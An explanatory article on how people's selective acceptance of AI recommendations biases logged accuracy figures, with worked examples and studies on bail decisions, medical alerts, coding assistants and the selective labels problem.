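# Selective use of AI recommendations and the selection effects it creates

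## What a log of AI recommendations shows and what it leaves out

Many AI systems make recommendations that a person decides whether to follow. A judge reads a suggested bail decision, a doctor sees a warning about a drug dose, a programmer gets a proposed line of code, and a driver watches a self-steering car and can take back the wheel. Here, "recommendation" covers all of these outputs, and an "override" is a human decision that goes against one.

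Whoever runs such a system usually logs what it recommended and what people did next. These logs are large and easy to collect, but they can mislead about the quality of the AI, because people's reasons for following one recommendation and ignoring another are often related to whether the recommendation was good. This produces a selection effect, meaning that the cases someone observes differ from the full set of cases because of how they came to be observed.

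A log may not even record whether each recommendation was correct. GitHub, which sells the AI coding assistant Copilot, publishes a list of the usage data that its customers can export. The list includes how many suggestions Copilot showed, how many the programmers accepted, and how many lines of code they added, broken down by editor and programming language, but it has no field for whether a suggestion was correct.

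### One thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, and assume for now that an outside checker can tell that 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The user doesn't have this checker but can sometimes spot mistakes, and follows 90% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
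| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Four different percentages come out of this table, and each has people who would quote it.

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the user followed, is 78%. Software companies and their customers like this measure because a computer can calculate it without anyone checking anything. GitHub tells administrators that a rising acceptance rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness".

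Accuracy among accepted recommendations is 720 out of 780, or 92.3%. A vendor might quote this figure, and so might a hospital manager who cares about what reaches the patient, because it describes the advice people acted on. Anyone who checks only the recommendations people used will also get this figure.

Accuracy among rejected recommendations is 80 out of 220, or 36.4%. Safety researchers tend to report the complement, the share of overrides that were justified, which here is 63.6%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reviewed patients' charts for a sample of 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, to judge how many of the overrides were clinically defensible.

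Standalone accuracy, the share of all recommendations that are correct whether or not anyone followed them, is 80%. Regulators ask for this figure. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, published guidance in 2022 on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images. It recommends that makers report how the device performs "by itself, in the absence of any interaction with a clinician". Anyone considering letting the AI act without a person also needs this figure.

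The table also has 80 correct recommendations that the user rejected and 60 wrong ones that the user followed, so whether the user followed a recommendation does not show whether it was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The acceptance rate could still be 78% if the user made far more of both mistakes.

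### The odds rule

The jump from 80% to 92.3% follows a simple rule, which is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. Before the user does anything, the odds are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. The user is three times as likely to follow a correct recommendation as a wrong one (90% against 30%). Multiply 4 by 3 and the odds among accepted recommendations are 12 to 1, and 12 out of 13 is 92.3%. In general:

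```
odds of correct, among accepted =
    odds of correct, among all
    × (share of correct ones followed ÷ share of wrong ones followed)
```

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, which here is the user's acceptance. The formula also works for rejections. The user rejects 10% of correct recommendations and 70% of wrong ones, so a rejection divides the 4 to 1 odds that a recommendation is correct by seven. The new odds are 4 to 7, which is the 36.4% from before.

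The rule depends only on the ratio, not on the acceptance rate. Random selection therefore changes how many recommendations are accepted but not their accuracy. A user who follows 78% of recommendations at random accepts 624 correct ones and 156 wrong ones on average, so 80% of the accepted recommendations are correct, as in the full set. The accuracy would also be 80% if the user followed 10% at random.

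*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the accuracy of final decisions can vary at the same acceptance rate. In its example, an AI gets seven of ten yes-or-no decisions right, and a person follows seven of its recommendations. If the person follows the seven correct ones, all ten final decisions are right, because overriding a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four correct ones, only four final decisions are right. The share of accepted recommendations that are correct can therefore range from 57% to 100%, even though the acceptance rate is 70% in both cases. A person who couldn't tell good advice from bad would on average follow 70% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, and 58% of the final decisions would be right, compared with 70% if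 the AI decided everything.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment from which the ratio can be calculated for real people, because the experimenters knew the right answers and set the AI to be correct on 75% of trials. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the wrong. The ratio is about 1.2 in both conditions, well below the factor of 3 in the worked example. By the rule, accuracy among accepted recommendations is 78.4% in the first condition and 78.2% in the second, barely above the AI's own 75%, while the acceptance rate rises from about 65% to about 74%. Participants in the second condition agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at choosing when to agree. In both conditions, roughly two thirds of the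 advice they overrode was correct.

A ratio that modest can arise even if the person has no ability to spot AI errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms an opinion before seeing the advice, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switches to the AI's answer with some probability. For example, this person might be right 70% of the time alone, make mistakes unrelated to the AI's, and switch in exactly half of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, they would follow 85% of correct recommendations (70% by already agreeing and 15% by switching) and 65% of wrong ones (30% and 35%). The ratio of these rates is 1.3 and comes entirely from what the person already knew. With the 80% accurate AI of the worked example, 84% of accepted recommendations would be correct.

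### A weaker model with a better record

The share of accepted recommendations that are correct depends on the users as well as the AI, so it can rank two systems with different users in the wrong order. For example, a 70% accurate model whose users screen its recommendations carefully can score higher than an 80% accurate model whose users accept almost everything.

| | Stronger model, lenient users | Weaker model, careful users |
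|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Correct recommendations followed | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 80% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 69% |
| Accuracy among accepted | 82.6% | 91.3% |

A buyer who compares models by accuracy among accepted recommendations will pick the weaker one. The 91.3% figure is correct, and if these are yes-or-no decisions, the careful users also make better final decisions, 87% right against 80%. But the figure depends on both the model and its users. If the careful users had the stronger model and kept the same habits, the odds that an accepted recommendation is right would be 4 times 4.5, or 18 to 1, and accuracy among accepted recommendations would rise to 94.7%.

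The acceptance rate happens to rank the two models correctly here, but the stronger model's rate is as high as 92% partly because its users accept four out of five of its mistakes. The rate would have been lower if they had caught more of them.

### Four points where selection enters

The worked example has only one selection step, the user's choice. In practice there are at least four: which tasks reach the AI, which recommendations the system shows, which ones people follow, and which outcomes people record.

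**Which tasks reach the AI.** A programmer who gives the assistant routine functions and writes the difficult ones by hand will see higher accuracy than a colleague who does the opposite. In the odds rule, the choice of tasks sets the starting odds, the "4 to 1", before anyone accepts or rejects a recommendation. Even a perfectly measured standalone accuracy therefore depends on the mix of tasks tested. To address this, the FDA guidance suggests that makers test on consecutive cases from each hospital or clinic. It allows them to add diseased or difficult cases but warns that the resulting estimates may not carry over to ordinary patients, and it rules out adding cases based on how the device performed on them. The choice of users also matters. GitHub cautions that its comparison of engaged and passive Copilot users involves two different populations, which may differ in seniority or project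 complexity.

Some systems hold back recommendations that they rate as unpromising, so a log of what users saw has no trace of them. The code editor Cursor, for example, shows a suggestion only when its model's confidence in it is high enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a new model, trained on users' acceptances and rejections, that makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of activity, programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement is a drop in rejections. That may well be worth having, since bad suggestions interrupt people, but it is not the same as giving them more useful code.

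When an AI abstains, it can also change how people judge the cases left to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged patient cases alone, with an AI's predictions, or with an AI that abstained wherever a filter had marked its prediction as potentially harmful. Abstaining reduced the overall damage from automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine when it is wrong), but it increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was there. Accuracy computed on the displayed predictions would leave out the cases where these additional misses occurred.

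A log can be badly wrong about which recommendations people follow. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, audited 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of them and followed 182. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then read the patients' records to decide which alerts were clinically relevant. They found 14 relevant alerts in each group, 7% of the overridden ones and 7.7% of the followed ones, about what would be expected if the alerts had been sorted into the two groups by chance.

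But many physicians had withdrawn an order after an alert, which the log counted as following the alert, and then placed the same order again. When Park and colleagues counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, only 21 alerts remained that physicians had clearly followed, and 13 of those (62%) were relevant. Of the 355 overridden alerts, 15 (4%) were relevant. The reviewers could not classify the remaining six. By this count, the physicians look highly selective, although the log had made them look indifferent to relevance. The numbers are small and the reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as relevant, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but these problems can't explain a gap as wide as that between 7.7% and 62%.

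The worked example had a checker who knew the right answer to all 1,000 cases. Outside an experiment, the right answer often depends on what happens later, which depends on what the person decided, so the decision can affect which outcomes anyone records. For example, people discover a bug in a suggested line of code only if a programmer kept the line.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies a risk assessment tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, with no money deposited. The judge went against the tool in around 30% of cases. When the judge releases someone on a signature, the court eventually learns whether that person comes back for trial or gets arrested again. When the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns the counterfactual outcome, meaning what the same person would have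 done if released on a signature. Without it, we can't tell whether a recommendation to release that person was a good one. If the tool and the judge both chose cash bail, their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because the record would look the same if both were wrong.

Data have selective labels when a person's decision determines whether the outcome becomes known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term for the same gap in medical testing. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that would have tested it. For example, a doctor may treat a patient whom the system flagged, and the patient then never falls ill.

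Ben-Michael and colleagues show that records with this gap are not enough to calculate the error rate the tool would have if it decided alone, but are enough to put limits on it. These limits can be wide, as the worked example shows. If the checker sees only the 780 accepted recommendations and finds 720 correct and 60 wrong, the tool's standalone accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if all 220 overridden recommendations were wrong, to 94%, if all were correct. This range contains the true figure of 80% and is 22 points wide, which equals the override rate.

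## How people choose which recommendations to follow

In the worked example, the user followed 90% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. Researchers have described several habits that would change these percentages in different directions.

Automation bias affects which recommendations people follow. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) defines it as undue deference to an automated system by people who disregard contradictory information from other sources, or don't look for any. It leads people to follow a larger share of both correct and wrong recommendations, but the increase is mainly in wrong ones, because contradictory information is most likely to turn up when a recommendation is wrong.

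Algorithm aversion is distrust of an algorithm beyond what its record justifies. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans overall. Aversion lowers both percentages. When the AI is right 80% of the time, most of the recommendations people reject out of aversion are correct.

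Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits an existing belief, such as a stereotype about the person the decision is about. If the belief is unrelated to whether the recommendation is correct, selective adherence brings the percentages of correct and incorrect recommendations that people accept closer together, and acceptance differs between groups of cases instead.

Informed overriding happens when people reject a recommendation because of private information, meaning facts that they have and the AI lacks. For example, a doctor may override a drug alert because the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble, which the alert system has no record of. If the information is good, people follow fewer wrong recommendations and about as many correct ones. Private information can also lead to worse decisions, as when a judge gives too much weight to something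 seen in court.

Any of these can produce the same acceptance rate. Suppose four users each receive the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are correct:

| | Correct ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed overriding | 90% | 30% | 78% | 92.3% |
| Automation bias | 82% | 62% | 78% | 84.1% |
| Algorithm aversion | 85% | 50% | 78% | 87.2% |
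| Selective adherence | 78% | 78% | 78% | 80.0% |

The user with automation bias has evidence against most of the wrong recommendations. If they had weighed it properly, they would have followed 80% of the correct recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 66%. The averse user has less evidence, and without the aversion would have followed 95% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 88%. Their actual acceptance rate of 78% is therefore 12 points too high for the user with automation bias and 10 points too low for the averse user. The selective user also accepts 78%, following 95% of the recommendations that fit their beliefs and 61% of those that don't, with equal numbers of each.

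Accuracy among accepted recommendations differs between these four users, but it doesn't identify the habit either. Someone with weak evidence and no bias could also follow 82% of correct recommendations and 62% of wrong ones, so an experimenter can't detect a bias without knowing what evidence the person had.

### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc controlled that evidence. Participants acted as board members of an imaginary Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The instructions gave the score's accuracy as 95%. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had produced it.

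The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to go by the score or the evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted dropping the teacher with the 4 as following the score.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
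| Study 2, citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

If people defer to machines simply because they are machines, more people should have followed the algorithm's score than the consultants' score. The first two studies found no clear difference, and in the third, significantly fewer people followed the algorithm's score. Together, the first two studies could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points or more, so they might have missed a smaller automation bias.

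Around nine in ten participants went against a score that was supposedly 95% accurate. This can't have been algorithm aversion, because the citizens ignored the consultants' score just as often. Participants may have found a written evaluation more convincing than a number. They also used an unfamiliar tool only once, whereas much of the earlier evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and health care, where people use reliable automation routinely. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as officials get used to such systems.

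Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani. This name is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. For the other half, all three teachers had typical Dutch names. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

In study 2, 12.3% of participants (about 47 of 383) followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% (about 35 of 409) when she had a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered in advance (p = 0.04), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). Among the civil servants in study 3, the difference was reversed, with 5.0% following the low score for the Moroccan name and 8.3% for a Dutch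 one.

Splitting the results by the source of the score makes the evidence on algorithms look weaker:

| Share who followed the low score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Most of the effect in study 2 came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The gap was only one percentage point among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the two gaps do not differ significantly, and conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. That is a fair reading of the statistics, but the study provides very little evidence about algorithms in particular.

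The design also cannot distinguish participants who were inclined to drop El Amrani whatever her score from those who trusted the score more because it matched a stereotype. This is because the teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score. Separating the two groups would require a version in which El Amrani has the highest score.

### Was it the scandal?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants behaved differently because of the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to select benefit applications for closer checks, and officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, disproportionately those of foreign descent. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on February 2.

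Some of the evidence fits this explanation. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% the consultants', a gap that could easily be due to chance. This suggests the distrust of the algorithm came largely from people who had heard about such systems, although the group is small and, like everyone else, followed the consultants more often.

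However, that comparison is between algorithms and consultants, so it does little to explain why the stereotype effect vanished. The civil servants were also more lenient to El Amrani when the score came from consultants. A lesson about unreliable algorithms would not explain this, but a broader lesson about ethnic discrimination might, which is closer to what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc propose.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider two explanations besides the scandal. Civil servants may have had training that helps them resist prejudice, but the researchers doubt this because other studies find discrimination among trained officials too. Or the civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. Study 3 changed the participants, the panel and the date at once, so its data can't separate these explanations from the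 scandal, which is plausible but which nobody has tested directly. A survey of ordinary citizens in February 2021 would have helped, because they had seen the same news.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Judges, unlike survey participants, have something at stake in their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to study how recommendations affect real bail decisions. Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and court officers could tell judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants (those scoring 13 or less) without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the scoring method stayed the same.

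The cutoff lets Albright compare defendants who were almost equally risky. Before the law, those just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points are the estimated effect of the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail, the estimated effect is an increase of about 40%.

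The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so part of the 6.2 points could come from the prediction rather than the recommendation. To correct for this, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in lenient bail there was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which implies that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The corrected effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these marginal cases.

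Albright argues that judges responded to the recommendation, even though it was based on a risk level most of them already used, because it protected them from blame. The public sees a mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Under the law, a judge whose lenient decision went badly could blame the legislature.

Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people charged with misdemeanors who had a risk score of zero, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about their risk. This fits Albright's explanation but doesn't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason for overriding it, though "flight risk" was enough. Judges followed more recommendations even though the predictions hadn't improved.

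They did not all respond to the same degree. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, their rates differed by about ten points. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

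Most of this racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from selective adherence, in which a judge trusts a lenient recommendation more when the defendant is white. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

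In a hypothetical example, Judge A follows 60% of lenient recommendations and Judge B follows 40%, regardless of race. Each has 100 cases. Five of Judge A's defendants and 45 of Judge B's are Black, and the rest are white. In their pooled records, the judges follow the recommendation for 53% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants, an 11-point gap, even though neither judge considers race. The cause of the gap makes little difference to the defendants, since a larger share of the Black defendants are still treated more harshly at the same score.

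RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that racial disparities in detention decline as judges follow the recommendations more often, so more consistent adherence might narrow these disparities. It also reports that a judge's area, age and previous occupation help predict how often the judge follows the recommendations, but that half of the variation between judges remains unexplained.

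### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

Beck and colleagues tested how effort affects people's use of AI suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for carbon dioxide emission figures taken from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to do both made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect.

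The acceptances in such a system's log would look like automation bias, but some of these participants may have suspected an error and decided that fixing it wasn't worth the effort. A company could raise the acceptance rate of its suggestions in the same way, by making them harder to reject.

Participants' attitudes towards AI and automation predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked automation. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Still, two companies with the same AI could get quite different records because different kinds of people check its output.

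### When the AI says nothing

Comparing cases with and without a recommendation shows the recommendation's effect only if people without one behave as they would if there were no AI at all. The abstention experiment mentioned earlier, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption. In it, 259 clinicians chose among three treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. About half saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, a message that the AI deferred to them replaced the potentially harmful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

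These are the results for the treatment decisions where the AI's prediction was harmful:

| | Clinician alone | Harmful prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians may have missed more treatments when the AI abstained because they took an abstention on a disease as a hint that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The AI could also abstain on one disease while showing predictions for the others, which may have drawn clinicians' attention to those other diseases.

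An evaluator who used the abstentions as the baseline would conclude that harmful predictions lower accuracy by 5 points, from 55% to 50%, but the drop is 12 points when compared with clinicians working alone. The error is worse for missed treatments. Harmful predictions would appear to do no damage compared with abstentions (41% against 42%), but the rate of missed treatments is 10 points higher with them than when clinicians work alone.

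Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. But tired clinicians would probably make more mistakes of both kinds, and the rate of unneeded treatments barely changed. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, so this increase might fade with experience.

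### Agreement is not reliance

We can't tell how much a recommendation influenced someone unless we know what they would have decided without it. In Albright's data, judges already set lenient bail in about 31% of low and moderate risk cases before anyone recommended it, and the law raised this by about 15 percentage points. So roughly 46% of decisions matched the recommendation afterwards, and about two thirds of those matches would have happened anyway.

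Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They assume that the person forms an answer before seeing the AI's, and they count only the cases where the two answers differ:

```
reliance = probability that the person chooses the AI's answer,
           given that it differs from the person's own
```

The person in the earlier example is right 70% of the time alone, makes mistakes unrelated to those of an 80% accurate AI, and switches to the AI's answer in half of disagreements. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the two agree 620 times and disagree 380 times. The person switches in 190 of the disagreements, and so ends up with the AI's answer on 810 questions. The acceptance rate is therefore 81%, but reliance is only 50%.

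Guo and colleagues then ask how much better the person could have done. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

In the example, the AI is right in 240 of the disagreements and the person in 140. If the person had enough information to tell who was right each time, the best strategy would be to switch in exactly those 240 cases, a reliance of 63%. The person would then get all 380 disagreements right, plus the 560 questions that both get right, for a total of 940 correct answers. The available information usually isn't that good, which lowers the best possible score. Someone who switches only 190 times, but always when the AI is right, gets 890. The person in the example switches 190 times at random and gets 750. The reliance loss is therefore 50 answers (940 −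 890), and the discrimination loss is 140 (890 − 750).

Most of the possible gain comes from knowing when to switch to the AI's answer. Persuading this person to trust the AI more, so that they switch in 63% of disagreements but still at random, would add only about 13 correct answers.

Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance in real data. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from people accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little.

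In these terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion mainly cause reliance loss, while selective adherence mainly causes discrimination loss. Someone who follows advice when it fits a stereotype can follow the right share of recommendations overall and still choose the wrong recommendations to follow.

Researchers can't calculate this measure from ordinary logs, because the logs don't record the answer a person had in mind before seeing the AI's. They can ask for that answer first, but asking may change how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest, in which some participants gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's and others saw both together. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

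Some field evidence indicates that people differ in how well they pick out good advice from a language model. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen small business owners in Kenya access to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Otis, Clarke and colleagues report in a working paper on the experiment that owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so they attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) write in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that the weaker performers followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out.

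The experiment randomised access to the assistant, not which advice people followed, so the role of selection is inferred by ruling out other explanations. The effects of choosing advice and carrying it out are also hard to separate, because an owner can choose good advice and carry it out badly. GPT-4 is much weaker than the models of late 2026, which probably give bad advice less often and so leave people less to filter out.

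## Outcomes that are known only for some decisions

In the abstention experiment, the researchers knew the right treatment for every patient. But a court finds out whether a defendant would misbehave before trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formalised this situation, with bail as an example. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the definition out. Each defendant has a true outcome, which is whether they would return to court without committing another crime if released. The data contain this outcome for some defendants and a blank for the rest:

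```
recorded outcome = true outcome,  if the judge releases
                   blank,         if the judge detains
```

The true outcome is what a person would do if released, so it exists for everyone, including people in jail. Recording the missing outcomes as "no misconduct" would be a mistake, because someone in jail has had no chance to skip court.

Now add an AI that recommends release or detention:

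| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends release | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |
| AI recommends detention | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |

Whatever the AI recommends, the court can see how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge releases them. If the AI recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, the court can't check the AI's prediction. If the AI recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the court can check it, but one defendant's good behavior doesn't prove the prediction wrong, since most people with a 30% risk of misconduct behave well. The misconduct rate across many such releases is a better test.

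Missing outcomes matter most for a tool whose main benefit would be to find people whom judges jail unnecessarily. Court records don't show how those people would have behaved if released, so the records alone can't establish the benefit. It is easier to detect a tool that recommends jail too often, because judges will release some of the people it recommends jailing.

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines whether the outcome is observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, student placement, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this gap from the problem of decisions that change the outcome, as when a treatment prevents an illness.

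### Verification bias and reject inference

Medical statisticians and lenders faced versions of this problem long before machine learning researchers. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* traces the medical version, verification bias, to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. This bias arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients they select.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A cheap test flags 80 of them, and also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors send every flagged patient for the definitive test, but only a tenth of the others. They confirm the disease in the 80 sick patients who were flagged and in 2 of the 20 who were missed. Among patients who had the definitive test, the cheap test seems to catch 80 out of 82 cases, or 98%, when it actually catches 80% of all cases. It also seems to clear only 47% of healthy patients (81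 out of 171), when it clears 90%.

If the doctors chose the unflagged patients at random, counting each of them ten times recovers both true figures. This remedy doesn't work for bail, because judges don't choose at random whom to release. Researchers can also often go back and test more patients for the disease, but they can't find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

Lenders see repayment only from applicants whose loans they approve. Reject inference means estimating how the rejected applicants would have repaid and using those estimates to build the next credit model. Crook and Banasik put the obvious doubt in the title of a 2004 paper, *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?*

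In lending, a scoring model may make the decision by itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that computes a score from the applicant's recorded features, where the lender learns the outcome only if the score reaches a cutoff. The decision doesn't depend on anyone's private impression, so the lender knows exactly why each outcome is missing. But nobody below the cutoff gets a loan, so there are no similar borrowers who could show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Judges, by contrast, often release one of two defendants with near-identical files and detain the other, which provides similar cases to learn from, but the files don't contain the reasons for the different decisions.

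### What the judge sees in court

The usual way to deal with missing outcomes is to find released defendants who resemble the detained ones on paper and let them stand in. This fails if the judge used private information. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files, but half of them seem reassuring in court and half seem worrying:

| | Defendants | Released | Misconduct rate if released |
|---|---|---|---|
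| Reassuring in court | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Worrying in court | 100 | 10 | 50% |

Among the 100 people released, 14 misbehave (9 from the first group and 5 from the second). An analyst who sees only the files will conclude that defendants like these have a 14% risk. If the judge had released all 200, 60 would have misbehaved, or 30%.

Chen and colleagues show that the error remains however large the sample gets, because the released and detained groups differ in something the data don't include. Adjusting for both the recorded and the private information would remove the error, but the analyst has only the recorded information.

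Recent statistical methods make better use of the recorded features, but they don't solve the problem of selection based on unrecorded information. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines a model that predicts outcomes with one that predicts which outcomes get recorded. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that its estimate holds up if either model is right, but it assumes that selection depends only on what the data contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under a similar assumption. When a judge has information that the algorithm lacks, it gives only a range, and only for particular ways of scoring errors.

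The assumption is reasonable for a lender whose software makes every decision from a form, but much less plausible in an emergency department. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies this second setting, using a model that reads heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test partly from the tracing and partly from clinical information that the model doesn't get.

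Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. If judges detain 40% of one group and 20% of another, the share of missing outcomes is twice as large for the first group, and an AI's error rates for the two groups are no longer comparable. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows analytically that naive fixes for hiring and lending data do not guarantee fairness.

### The best and worst cases

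Suppose all 1,000 recommendations in the worked example are to approve a loan, and a recommendation is correct if the borrower would repay. The lender learns whether a recommendation was correct only for the 780 it follows.

As before, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 220 applicants would have repaid. In general:

```
lowest possible accuracy  = share followed × accuracy among followed
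highest possible accuracy = lowest possible accuracy + share rejected
```

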